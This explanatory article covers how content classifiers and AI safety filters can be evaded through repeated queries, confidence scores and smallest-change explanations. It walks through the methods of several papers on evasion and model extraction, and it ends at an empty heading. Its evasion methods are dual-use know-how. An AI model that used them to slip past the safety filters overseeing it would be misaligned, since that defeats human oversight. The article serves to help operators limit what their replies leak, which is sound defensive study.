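# How explanations from content classifiers help users evade AI safety filters, and how to limit what they reveal

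## What content classifiers decide and what users are told

A content classifier is a program that scores text, images or exchanges with an AI model against a policy, then allows or blocks them. Social media platforms run classifiers on members' posts. AI companies run them as safety filters on users' requests and models' answers. When a classifier blocks something, its operator must choose how much to tell the user. A more detailed explanation helps someone whose harmless message was blocked by mistake, but it also reveals something about how the classifier decides, which can help someone else reword a prohibited message and try again.

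### Score, threshold and decision boundary

Most classifiers compute a score for how strongly the input resembles what the policy prohibits, then block the input if the score reaches a threshold. *FlexGuard* (2026) describes a classifier with scores from 0 to 100 and suggests thresholds of 20 for strict enforcement, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose. A message with a score of 50 is therefore blocked under strict and moderate enforcement but allowed under loose. An operator with a small set of hand-labelled examples can instead test every threshold on them and keep the one that best balances missed violations against wrongful blocks.

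The scoring method and the threshold together determine the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the decision changes from allow to block. Two messages that differ by a single word can lie on opposite sides of it. No one writes this boundary down, and users see only which side a particular message fell on.

Large operators often chain several classifiers. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a first stage that uses little compute to screen every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate second stage. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because each leads to a second check rather than a refusal, and the user sees only the final decision.

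### Three events that look like a refusal

A platform may remove a post that other people have already read. Platforms often divide moderation between classifiers and staff. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the social network Bluesky, software applies labels such as nudity, graphic media and self-harm, while human moderators decide what counts as rude, intolerant or threatening.

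A safety filter is a separate program that runs alongside an AI model. It can stop an exchange, even after the model has begun to write an answer.

The model itself may also decline a request because its developer trained it to turn down requests of that kind. The model generates this refusal as text, without relying on a separate classifier's score and threshold. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals*, a filter's block arrives with a machine-readable marker and a category, while a model's own refusal arrives as ordinary text. A chat user may have no way to tell which occurred.

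### Errors, and why rare misuse makes them common

A classifier produces a false positive when it blocks permitted content and a false negative when it lets prohibited content through. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured both in language models, using about 1,400 test items, half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, including a sentence about how hard and freeing it was to come out to one's parents. OLMo-2-7B flagged only about 10% of the harmless items but missed 54% of the harmful ones, including a statement that disabled children should be kept out of public schools. Models that made fewer errors of one kind tended to make more of the other. The same tradeoff applies when an operator adjusts a single classifier's threshold, since raising it blocks fewer permitted messages but lets more prohibited ones through.

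Prohibited requests make up far less than half of real traffic, so even an accurate filter can block more permitted requests than prohibited ones. Suppose an AI service receives one million requests, of which 100 seek something prohibited. If its filter catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, it blocks 95 prohibited requests and 9,999 permitted ones.

| | Requests | Blocked | Allowed |
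|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The filter decides 99% of all requests correctly, but only 95 of the 10,094 requests it blocks are prohibited, which is less than 1%. In general, the share of blocked requests that are prohibited is πc / (πc + (1 − π)f), where π is the share of all requests that are prohibited, c is the share of prohibited requests that the filter blocks, and f is the share of harmless requests that it blocks. When π is very small, most blocked requests are harmless unless f is even smaller.

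Some filters reach a very small f. Anthropic reports that its two-stage system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of deployment; *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the research paper on the system, gives the same figure for production traffic as a whole. If f were 0.05% and the rest of the example stayed the same, the filter would block about 500 harmless requests and 95 prohibited ones, so about five out of six blocked requests would still be harmless.

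Measurements on a live platform support this. Majumdar and colleagues judged 2.7% of 1,000 randomly drawn Bluesky posts unsafe. Of the posts that the best model they tested flagged in that sample, 55% were unsafe, compared with 88% in a second sample where 84% of posts were unsafe. The rarity of unsafe posts doesn't fully explain the gap, because the model also caught a smaller share of them in the random sample (67% against 97%), and that sample held only about 27 unsafe posts. Bluesky's own system wrongly flagged none of the posts in the random sample, but it found only 12% of those the researchers considered unsafe.

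Hu's method of comparing classifiers helps explain that last result. It scores each one by a weighted sum of its errors, (1 − π) × false-positive rate + π × λ × miss rate, where π is the harmful share of traffic and λ is the number of wrongful blocks that one missed violation is worth. Lower scores are better. With both errors weighted equally and harm at 5% of traffic or less, OLMo-2-7B scored best, even though it missed more than half of the harmful items. A larger λ favours models that miss less. An operator guarding against catastrophic misuse will set λ high and accept many wrongful blocks.

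Large platforms publish error figures that seem to conflict because their denominators differ. Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines precision as the share of the content it acted against that truly broke its rules. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts average precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. For December 2024, Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) put the mistakes at one to two in ten actions, excluding large spam attacks. Yet Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced in a quarter. Both kinds of figure can be true, and both rest on Meta's own labelling of samples. The 0.1% figure is relevant to someone about to post, while the one in eleven or twelve is relevant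 to someone who has just received a removal notice. Even the latter is an average over very different rules. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of items of spam a quarter and on fewer than ten million for violence and incitement.

Meta has put its enforcement attempts at about 100 million a day. The Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation, noted that at that volume even 99% accuracy would leave a million mistakes daily.

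### The written policy and the learned rule

A policy is a text. The rule that a classifier applies to a message is something else, and the two can disagree.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains how the gap arises in a traditional classifier. People label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under the policy, and training adjusts the program until its output matches their labels. The program never receives the policy text. It learns regularities in the examples, some of which may be accidental. Suppose a board-game forum bans members from selling things, and nearly all the advertisements in its classifier's training data happen to give a collection time. The classifier may then treat any arrangement to collect something as a sign of a sale, though the forum's rules include no such test.

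A newer method, which *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) contrasts with the older one, needs no labelled data and instead gives a large language model the policy along with the content to judge. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way. An operator can change the policy by editing its text, without retraining the model. This narrows the gap between the written policy and the classifier's decisions but doesn't close it. *Case as Judge* (2026) notes that minor changes in a policy's wording or presentation can alter decisions on the same content. Hu's tests only partly support this. Rewording the instruction preserved a model's general tendency to over-block or under-block in 11 of 12 cases, but swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", which have nothing to do with the policy, reversed it in four.

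Models also sometimes depart from the criterion they are given. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026), some models blocked requests that mentioned harmful procedures even though the stated criterion allowed them, apparently out of general caution. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) concludes that putting a policy in a prompt does not by itself make enforcement stable. OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its policy-reading model, so this older kind of classifier is unlikely to disappear soon.

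The public text may not be the whole policy. Facebook kept the detailed guidelines for its reviewers internal until it announced their publication in *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process* (2018). Majumdar and colleagues count more than 26,000 words in Meta's current policy and about 3,000 in that of Bluesky, which has not published its rules for human moderators.

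When a classifier's learned rule differs from the policy, honest users and evaders need different information. A user who broke the policy unknowingly needs to read it, but rereading it doesn't help a user who followed it and was flagged by mistake. An evader looks for messages that the policy forbids but the learned rule allows. Publishing the policy gives evaders little help in finding these messages, but describing the learned rule helps them much more.

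### Eight kinds of reply

Suppose a member of the board-game forum writes, "I have a spare copy of the game, free to anyone who can pick it up on Saturday." The forum allows gifts, but the classifier gives the post an advertising score of 63, above the threshold of 60. The forum could respond in any of the following ways, listed from least to most detailed.

| Kind of reply | What the member sees |
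|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing unusual: the post appears on the member's own screen and nowhere else |
| Bare block | "We did not publish your post." |
| Reason code | "Reason: advertising." |
| Policy text | "Members may not offer goods for sale." |
| Score or severity level | "Advertising score 63 out of 100. We block posts from 60 upwards." |
| Highlighted words | The post again, with "free" and "pick it up on Saturday" marked |
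| Written rationale | "The post offers an item and sets a time for collection, as sales listings usually do." |
| Smallest-change explanation | "We would have published this post without the words 'on Saturday'." |

A reason code is one of a short, fixed list of grounds for a decision. A smallest-change explanation, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation, gives the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. Operators can combine these kinds of explanation, and the law sometimes sets a minimum for what users must be told, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for hosting services.

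The first four replies disclose at most the decision and the part of the policy behind it. The replies from the score downwards begin to describe the learned rule. Written rationales can do either, because a language model can produce one that merely paraphrases the policy or one that names the features that counted against the message. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* says the model can explain its decisions, but the explanation goes to the developer, who chooses whether users see any of it.

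More detailed explanations don't always help the member more. The policy text would puzzle this member, who was selling nothing, but it would give them an argument for an appeal. The smallest-change explanation would let them publish the post at once, but it wouldn't tell them why Saturday matters. Silence is less safe for the operator than it looks, because a member who checks from a second account learns as much as they would from a bare block.

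### One reply for two readers

The forum's software cannot distinguish a generous member from a dealer who keeps posting listings under new names, so both receive the same kind of reply. If the dealer's listing also fails by a small margin and the reply gives the words "on Saturday" as the reason, the dealer deletes them, and the next listing may be accepted even though it still advertises the forbidden sale.

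A query is one submission to a classifier and the reply it returns. Iterative evasion means changing prohibited content over repeated queries until the classifier allows it. Leakage is what a user can learn from a reply about the decision rule that wasn't already known, so quoting a public policy leaks very little beyond which part of it was at issue. Recourse is a practical way for someone whose content was blocked to get a different decision, either by changing the content or by appealing.

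People who work in moderation know this conflict well. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) draws on workshops held in 2022 with 33 practitioners from companies, universities and civil society. One research scientist said companies were reluctant to explain their moderation because they feared "the bad actors who game their systems". Casey Fiesler, a professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, described the problem for TikTok creators, who at the time received notices that cited a breach of the guidelines without naming the rule: "You don't know how to not break it again." These are experienced people's accounts of motives and frustrations, and they do not establish how often explanations help evaders, or how much.

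Misuse is rare, which suggests that most people who run into a sensitive filter are innocent and that they suffer most of the harm from vague replies. But evaders receive a disproportionate share of the replies. The member with the spare game will probably read one reply, then edit the post or give up, while the dealer can come back fifty times and record every answer.

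## How repeated queries reveal a decision rule

The dealer can learn a lot from fifty replies, even if each is only "allowed" or "blocked". How much the dealer learns depends on the shape of the classifier's rule and on whether the replies include a score. The dealer's goal also matters, because building a working copy of the rule usually takes far more queries than finding a single listing that passes. A filter with only two features is simple enough to work through in full.

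### A filter with two features

Suppose a filter measures how strongly each post describes an item (a) and how strongly it arranges a handover (b). The filter gives each post a score of 3a + 4b and blocks any post that scores above 10. The dealer's listing has a = 2 and b = 2, so it scores 14 and the filter blocks it. The dealer knows what the filter measures and can write a post with any values of a and b, but doesn't know the numbers 3, 4 and 10.

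On a graph with axes a and b, the decision boundary is the straight line 3a + 4b = 10, and any two points on it determine the line. To find one of them from allow-or-block replies, the dealer keeps b at 2 and varies a. The filter blocks the post at a = 2 and allows it at a = 0, so the decision changes somewhere in between. Testing a post at the midpoint shows which half contains the change, and each further query halves the remaining interval.

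| Query | Value of a (b stays at 2) | Reply | The decision changes between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Blocked | 0 and 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Allowed | 0.5 and 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | Blocked | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.625 | Allowed | 0.625 and 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.6875 | Blocked | 0.625 and 0.6875 |
| 6 | 0.6563 | Allowed | 0.6563 and 0.6875 |
| 7 | 0.6719 | Blocked | 0.6563 and 0.6719 |
| 8 | 0.6641 | Allowed | 0.6641 and 0.6719 |

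Eight queries place the crossing at about (0.67, 2), to within 0.01. The number of halvings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the starting interval divided by the desired precision, rounded up, and log₂(2 / 0.01) is about 7.6. The same search with *a* held at 2 finds the crossing at (2, 1) in another eight queries. Only one line runs through both points. The dealer has used 19 queries in total, counting the original listing and the two posts that established the far ends of the intervals.

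These replies reveal the boundary between allowed and blocked posts, but not the exact formula the filter uses. A filter that blocked posts when 6a + 8b exceeded 20 would make the same decision in every case, so no number of allow-or-block replies could show which of the two formulas was in use. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to get posts through.

If the filter reports scores, the dealer needs far fewer queries. The listing at (2, 2) scores 14, a version at (1, 2) scores 11 and a version at (2, 1) scores 10. Lowering a by one reduces the score by three and lowering b by one reduces it by four, so the weights are 3 and 4. Since 3 × 2 + 4 × 2 = 14, the formula has no added constant, and the dealer now knows it exactly from three replies. If the filter doesn't report the threshold, the dealer still knows that a score of 10 passes and 11 doesn't, and can locate the threshold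 to within 0.01 with seven more queries.

The gap widens with the number of features. With 1,000 features, a search of eight queries along each one takes about 8,000 queries, while scores require 1,001, one for each weight and one for the constant. For ten times the precision, the dealer needs three more search queries per feature, or about 11,000 in all, but no more scores. The 8,000 estimate is also optimistic because it assumes that changing any one feature can reverse the decision, and many of the 1,000 will be too weak to do that alone.

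### Finding a cheap message that passes

The dealer may not need to find the line, because the first halfway post in the search along b, (2, 1), passed. A smallest-change explanation could have made even that search unnecessary.

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) was the first paper to define the evader's task in these terms. The evader starts with an ideal message that the classifier blocks and another message that it allows. Every departure from the ideal message has a cost to the evader. For example, a spam email that no longer names the product sells less of it. In the paper's main case, the cost of a message x is the sum of cᵢ|xᵢ − x*ᵢ| over all features, where x* is the ideal message and cᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. The evader tries to find an allowed message with the lowest possible cost, or a cost within some factor of the lowest. Lowd and Meek call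 a type of classifier learnable if the evader can do this with a number of queries that grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of features and the length of the description of the classifier and the starting messages.

They proved that an evader can do this for any linear classifier, meaning one that compares a weighted sum with a threshold, as the toy filter does. If the features can take any numerical value, the evader can get as close to the lowest cost as desired. The evader first changes the blocked message into the allowed one, one feature at a time, until the decision flips. The last feature changed must carry weight, and a binary search on its value finds a message just beside the boundary. There, even a weak feature can flip the decision, so one search per feature measures their relative weights. The evader then returns to the ideal message and changes only the feature with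 the highest ratio of weight to cost. In the toy filter, if both features cost the same to change, that feature is b, because lowering b by 1 is enough, whereas a would have to fall by 1.33. If b cost twice as much per unit, lowering a would cost less.

The proof generously assumes that the evader knows which features the classifier uses, can submit any combination of values, and faces a classifier that doesn't change during the search. Lowd and Meek call the free choice of queries and the known costs an idealisation. They leave open whether knowledge used to defeat a spam filter today would still work after its operator retrains it.

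The result is weaker for spam filters that use yes-or-no features, such as whether an email contains a particular word, as filters of the time also did. A word with a small weight affects the decision only when the other words bring the total almost exactly to the threshold, and the evader can't approach the threshold gradually because each word is either present or absent. Lowd and Meek showed that deciding whether a given word can ever matter is as hard as the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a list of whole numbers add up to a given total and which no known method solves efficiently in every case. But they also showed that, when all changes count equally, an evader can find a message that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The evader starts with the allowed message and keeps undoing changes, or replacing two with one, as long as the result passes. If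 a message with fewer than half as many changes could pass, one of its changes would have to achieve more than the two weakest changes in the current message combined, and the search would already have made that swap.

They then simulated the attack on two linear spam filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model, which they trained on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages. The evader could add or disguise words from one of three lists.

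| Words available | Filter | Median queries | Most queries | Median words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Naive Bayes | 261,000 | 6,472,000 | 23 |
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Maximum entropy | 119,000 | 646,000 | 10 |
| 1,000 most common | Naive Bayes | 25,000 | 656,000 | 34 |
| 1,000 most common | Maximum entropy | 10,000 | 95,000 | 12 |
| 1,000 chosen at random | Naive Bayes | 23,000 | 755,000 | 31 |
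| 1,000 chosen at random | Maximum entropy | 9,000 | 78,000 | 12 |

The resulting message's cost was within 17% of the lowest possible in more than half the runs, and never more than 50% above it. These figures exclude the runs that could not start because the evader found no word that mattered, which made up 16% of runs against the naive Bayes filter and 28% against the other. The totals are much larger than the dealer's fifty attempts, but they count the attempts needed to find a nearly optimal message with a procedure designed to be easy to analyse. Lowd and Meek, who designed it, note that someone who knows the domain could manage with far fewer.

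### Evading a rule without copying it

Lowd and Meek's method for numerical features estimates all the weights, so the evader ends up with a copy of the classifier even if they only wanted to evade it. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, showed that evasion does not require estimating all the weights. They also went beyond straight boundaries, to any classifier whose blocked or allowed region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. A disc is convex, as is each side of a straight line, but a crescent is not.

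Suppose the toy filter's blocked region is convex, and the evader first tests changes totaling 0.5 units. The evader submits the four messages that put the whole change into one feature: (1.5, 2), (2.5, 2), (2, 1.5) and (2, 2.5). The filter blocks all four. Every message within 0.5 units of change lies inside the diamond with these four corners, so by convexity the filter blocks those too, and four queries have ruled out infinitely many messages. When the total change is 1 unit, the corner at (2, 1) passes. The smallest change that passes the filter is therefore above 0.5 and no higher than 1, and repeatedly halving this range narrows it down.

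With n features, each round takes at most 2n queries, and searching some directions more deeply before trying the rest reduces the total further. Nelson and colleagues also proved that no method relying on allow-or-block replies can guarantee finding an allowed message nearly as close to the ideal message as possible with fewer than n queries. With fewer queries than features, some direction remains unexplored, and the boundary could be much closer to the ideal message in that direction.

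Copying such a classifier can be far harder. *Learning convex bodies is hard* (2009), by Luis Rademacher and Navin Goyal, proved that learning an arbitrary convex region to within a relative error of ε requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with √(n/ε), where n is the number of features, even if the learner may also ask whether chosen points lie inside. *Kruskal-Katona for convex sets, with applications* (2019) found that the problem remains hard even when a very poor copy is acceptable. For some families of convex regions that are symmetric about a centre, a learner limited to a polynomial number of queries can do little better than guess whether a random point lies inside when the number of features is large. These results concern the hardest members of a broad class, which also includes regions that are easy to copy, such as the toy filter's, with its straight boundary.

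The difference arises because a copy has to agree with the original nearly everywhere, while an evader needs only one message that, given the replies so far, is certain to pass and to differ little from what they want to send. Thousands of rules may fit those replies but disagree widely about other messages, and the evader has no reason to find out which one the classifier uses.

The difficulty of evasion can depend, though, on how the evader measures changes to the ideal message. Suppose a filter has 1,000 features, the evader knows the size of the smallest change that gets past it to within a factor of 100, and a change twice that size would be acceptable. If size is the sum of the changes to each feature, three rounds of at most 2,000 queries each will find an acceptable message. If size is instead the straight-line distance from the ideal message, Nelson and colleagues proved that the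 worst case requires at least α^((n − 2)/2) queries, where n is the number of features, α = (1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1), and 1 + ε is the acceptable multiple of the smallest size. Here α is 4/3 and the bound is more than 10⁶². The two results differ because messages at the same summed change from the ideal form a diamond with only 2n corners to check, while those at the same straight-line distance form a sphere, which takes exponentially many points to cover closely enough to rule out a gap.

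A guarantee that evasion takes only a polynomial number of queries can still be useless in practice. If the allowed region is the convex one, the best method they give samples it at random and needs on the order of n⁵ queries for n features, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 1,000 features that is 10¹⁵ queries, which would take more than 30,000 years at a thousand queries a second.

All these bounds concern allowed messages that are nearly as close as possible to the one the evader wanted to send. The evader has an allowed message from the start and uses queries to find one that better resembles the intended message.

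### Copying classifiers from their scores

By 2016, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a smaller company, BigML, were selling machine learning as an online service. A customer uploaded data, the service trained a model, and the customer or other users could then submit inputs and receive predictions. The replies gave both a label and a confidence value, the probability that the model assigned to its answer, often to many decimal places.

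Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tested how many such replies it takes to copy a model. They trained several kinds of models on public or synthetic data, queried them as an outsider would, and measured how often each copy agreed with the original. In logistic regression, a common two-class model, the score is a weighted sum converted to a number between 0 and 1. Reversing the conversion turns each reply into a linear equation in the unknown weights, so d + 1 replies are enough to copy a model with d features, just as three were enough for the toy filter. Copying the logistic regression models took 41 queries on average, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

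The researchers then withheld the scores and worked from labels alone.

| Model | Queries with scores | Queries with labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 (exact copy) | 2,050 (by Lowd and Meek's method) |
| Logistic regression, several classes | 260 (exact copy) | 26,000 (over 99.9% agreement) |
| Neural network with 20 hidden units | 5,410 (over 99.9% agreement) | 108,200 (about 99% agreement) |

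All the counts are averages. Withholding scores multiplied the number of queries by 20 to 100. The factor of 50 for two-class models is much larger than the toy filter's factor of eight, probably because the researchers wanted far more precise copies, and each extra halving takes one more query per feature. Withholding scores added fewer queries when the copy could be less exact. One method fitted a provisional copy, then queried the inputs that copy classified with the least certainty, and reached 99% agreement with 827 queries.

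Confidence scores can also reveal a model's rules when there are no equations to solve. A decision tree sorts inputs through a series of tests into a limited number of end points, and BigML attached a confidence value to each. When these values differed, they identified the end points, so Tramèr and colleagues could change one feature at a time and see when the input reached a different one. They made an exact copy of a tree with 26 end points using 1,150 queries to BigML's live service. On Amazon's service, copying one regression model took 1,485 queries and two and a half minutes, and cost 15 cents. The researchers had trained both models in their own accounts, and they informed the companies before publishing.

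Rounding the scores to four or five decimal places had no effect on the copying of multi-class regression models. Rounding to two or three places weakened the copying, but it was still far more efficient than using labels alone.

An evader who has a copy of the classifier can test drafts out of the operator's sight and submit only one that should pass. The copy doesn't have to match the original closely. Tramèr and colleagues cite work from the same year by Nicolas Papernot and others, in which a substitute network that matched its target only about 80% of the time could still be used to produce inputs that usually fooled the target.

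These experiments date from an earlier period of machine learning. The neural networks had about 1,100 adjustable parameters on average, and the inputs were mostly short rows of figures such as survey answers. The experiments showed that a score can reveal as much as dozens of allow-or-block replies when the model is simple enough for the difference to be measured.

### Why the counts do not carry over to large text classifiers

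Modern classifiers lie far outside this range, as a naive extrapolation shows. The label-only attack on neural networks used 100 queries for each adjustable number in the model. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the language models that Hu tested as a classifier, has about eight billion of these numbers, so copying it at the same rate would take 800 billion queries. This figure shouldn't reassure an operator, because it is for a nearly perfect copy, which an evader doesn't need, but it does show that the old query counts can't simply be scaled up.

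The toy search relied on a = 0.6641 being a possible post. Text has no such intermediate values, because a word is either present or absent, and replacing it with a near-synonym may change the score a lot or not at all. Lowd and Meek's results for yes-or-no features show how much this hinders the search in theory, even for an evader who knows that the features are words. A modern classifier converts text into long lists of internal numbers that users never see. Even someone who knew which numbers would pass would still have to find a sentence that produced them, and Nelson and colleagues describe working backwards from features to a real message as generally difficult. They add that real-world replies may be noisy or only partly visible.

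Straight boundaries are also easier to recover because a few points determine them completely. Suppose the toy filter multiplied its features instead of adding them, and blocked posts when a × b exceeded 2. Starting from (2, 2), the same two searches would find crossings at (1, 2) and (2, 1), and the dealer would draw the line a + b = 3 through them. By that line, a post at (1.45, 1.45) should pass, but the filter blocks it because the product is 2.10. A post at (0.5, 3) should be blocked, but the filter allows it because the product is 1.5. With two features, a few more queries would reveal the curve. A large language model can combine thousands of features in ways that vary from one topic to another, so crossings found while rewording one message may be of little use for the next. No one has shown that the allowed or blocked region of such a classifier is convex, and without that property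 the guarantees of Nelson and colleagues do not apply.

With text, it is also harder to measure how much the evader gives up by making a change. In the toy filter, lowering b from 2 to 1 always counts as one unit. In a sentence, deleting "not" reverses the meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it, so a sum of separate word changes can't measure the loss. The classifier's reply shows only whether the new text passes, and the evader must judge whether it still serves its purpose. A spammer has to check that the email would still sell the product. Someone trying to get prohibited help from an AI model needs a reworded request that the model still understands, and the answer may then have to pass another filter.

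None of this shows that large text classifiers are harder to evade than the simple ones. The flexibility of language that defeats the halving search also provides a huge number of ways to express one idea, and a classifier may allow some of them. An evader might find a natural rewording that passes within ten queries, and no theorem about linear filters rules that out. The number of attempts needed to evade a particular text classifier therefore has to be measured.

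## What a smallest-change explanation gives away

A smallest-change explanation gives the user a message that the filter would allow, which an evader would otherwise have to search for query by query. Because this is the allowed message closest to the original, the user also learns that any smaller change would have failed.

### How the operator calculates it

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed this kind of explanation for automated decisions about people. In their example, a bank rejects an applicant who earns £30,000 and explains that it would have lent to someone earning £45,000. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or change something to get a better result next time. People can do all of this without knowing how the model works. This made the approach attractive, because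 a neural network can contain millions of internal values that no lay reader could follow and that companies don't want to publish.

The calculation starts from the original input x and a target score y′, and looks for the altered input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model's score, d is the distance between the original and altered inputs, and λ is the weight given to reaching the target rather than staying close to the original. In practice the operator solves for x′ with a small λ, then keeps raising λ and solving again until the score is close enough to the target.

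The toy filter blocks posts when 3a + 4b exceeds 10, and the target for the dealer's listing at (2, 2) is 10. If d is the squared straight-line distance, the calculation goes as follows.

| λ | Suggested post | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (1.657, 1.543) | 11.14 |
| 1 | (1.538, 1.385) | 10.15 |
| 10 | (1.522, 1.363) | 10.02 |
| Unlimited | (1.520, 1.360) | 10.00 |

A smallest-change explanation solves almost exactly the problem that Lowd and Meek set their simulated spammer, which was to find the smallest change that would get a message past a spam filter. The difference is that the operator, rather than the spammer, chooses how to measure the change. The spammer typically needed thousands of queries to get near the solution. If the filters had given exact smallest-change explanations that counted changed words, one reply would have been enough.

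Wachter and colleagues argued that these explanations were less likely to lead to gaming than full disclosure of a model, provided that operators set reasonable limits on how many they must give. For some classifiers, though, even a single explanation reveals too much.

### One reply can reveal a whole linear rule

The nearest allowed post to the listing at (2, 2) is (1.52, 1.36), the point where a circle growing around the listing would first touch the boundary. A circle's radius meets a tangent at a right angle, so the step from the listing to that post, (−0.48, −0.64), is perpendicular to the boundary. The step's components are in the ratio 3 to 4, which gives the dealer the boundary's direction. Combined with the one known point on the boundary, this gives the line 3a + 4b = 10. Finding the same line from allow-or-block replies took 19 queries.

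In *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) proved that the same thing works for a linear classifier with any number of features. One exact reply is enough if the distance is differentiable, which roughly means that the set of points at a given distance has no corners. They assume that inputs can take any numerical value and that the user knows which distance the operator minimises. As with allow-or-block replies, the user recovers the boundary but not the exact formula.

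The reply need not be very precise either. Every suggested post in the table lies on the same line from (2, 2), so even the rough answer at λ = 0.1 reveals the 3-to-4 ratio. The dealer would still have to find where the boundary crosses that line, but could do so with a short binary search.

With 1,000 features, a single smallest-change explanation can replace the estimated 8,000 or so queries needed when the classifier replies only "allow" or "block". But that explanation would list a small change to every feature with a nonzero weight, and no one could act on a thousand small changes.

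### Readable advice reveals less, until there is more of it

Wachter and colleagues preferred a distance measure that produces shorter advice. They divide the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies across the data, then add up the results. Minimising this sum tends to concentrate the change in a few features, so the advice has fewer changes to list.

They tried both approaches on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, an entrance exam score and their race, which the data recorded as 0 for white and 1 for black. With straight-line distance, one suggestion set a student's race to 0.3. With the weighted sum, and with race restricted to 0 or 1, the advice for the same student was that an exam score of 34 instead of 39 would have produced an average prediction. For the two black students in their examples, the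 suggested change included being white. Someone whom a model treats unfairly needs this leak, because it is evidence that the decision depended on race. However, a suggestion that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant.

Suppose the toy filter's operator minimises the plain sum of the two changes. Posts at an equal distance from the listing then form a diamond instead of a circle. As the diamond grows, it first touches the boundary at its corner, (2, 1), so the advice is to lower b by 1. The dealer learns that (2, 1) is on the boundary and that b counts for at least as much per unit as a, but many lines fit these facts. If the boundary were a + b = 3, a post at (1, 1.5) would pass, and if it were b = 1, the filter would block it. The post scores 9 and does pass, but the dealer can't know that from this reply.

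In this example, a second reply is enough to find the boundary. For a post at (0, 4), the nearest allowed post is (0, 2.5), and the line through (2, 1) and (0, 2.5) is the true boundary. For a linear classifier with p features, Otto and colleagues give a method that normally needs p + 1 such replies, the same number needed when the classifier reports scores. They found that adding a safety margin to the advice, so that the suggested change doesn't stop exactly on the boundary, roughly doubles the number of queries.

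So the readable form of advice also gives away less of a linear rule. Wachter and colleagues recommended offering several different suggestions, because a single one may concern something the person can't change. But offering several suggestions can reveal more of the rule. The forum might reply, "Lower b by 1, or lower a by 1.33." Each suggestion gives a point on the boundary, and two points determine the line, so the dealer can again work out the whole rule from one reply.

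A dealer who only wants to publish one listing, not copy the rule, can stop at the first suggestion, since (2, 1) passes. Knowing the whole line helps this dealer mainly if the operator's distance doesn't match how hard each change is for the dealer, so that lowering a would be easier. The one-feature reply omits that option.

### Curved boundaries and decision trees

A single reply can reveal a lot about one side of a curved boundary, even though it can't reveal the boundary itself. The version of the toy filter that multiplies its features blocks posts when a × b exceeds 2. The nearest allowed post to (2, 2) is about (1.41, 1.41), where the tangent to the curve is a + b = 2.83. The blocked region is convex, so it lies entirely on one side of this tangent, and any post with a + b below 2.83 is certain to pass.

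The tangent is too cautious in other places. A post at (0.5, 3) passes because its product is 1.5, but it lies on the wrong side of the line. If the dealer submits another blocked post at (1.5, 4.125), the nearest allowed post is (0.5, 4), and the tangent there is 8a + b = 8. The post at (0.5, 3) lies on the safe side of this new tangent. As the dealer collects more tangents, they form a many-sided shape around the blocked region that fits it more closely.

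Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, derived how the copy's expected error falls as the number of replies grows, assuming a convex boundary and exact nearest points. Their guarantee holds only with some probability for a common type of neural network whose boundary need not be convex, and it is approximate when the suggestions aren't the nearest possible.

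Decision trees are more exposed because their boundaries consist of flat pieces. Suppose a tree blocks a post if a is above 1 and b is above 1.5. The smallest change to the listing at (2, 2) is to lower b to 1.5, so the reply reveals both the feature and its exact cut-off. A second query at (1.2, 3) reveals the cut-off of 1 for a. The dealer must still rule out other branches, but each reply helps because every point closer to the query than the suggested one must get the same decision as the query.

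Khouna and colleagues (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, turned this into an attack that copies trees and ensembles of trees so that the copy gives the same answer as the original for every input. They compared its efficiency with the best achievable by an attacker who already knew the tree. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations and reported that this one often needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than PathFinding, the method Tramèr and colleagues used to copy trees on BigML. They point out that an operator can't rely on spotting heavy traffic if a full copy no longer requires it.

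### When good advice is also an adversarial example

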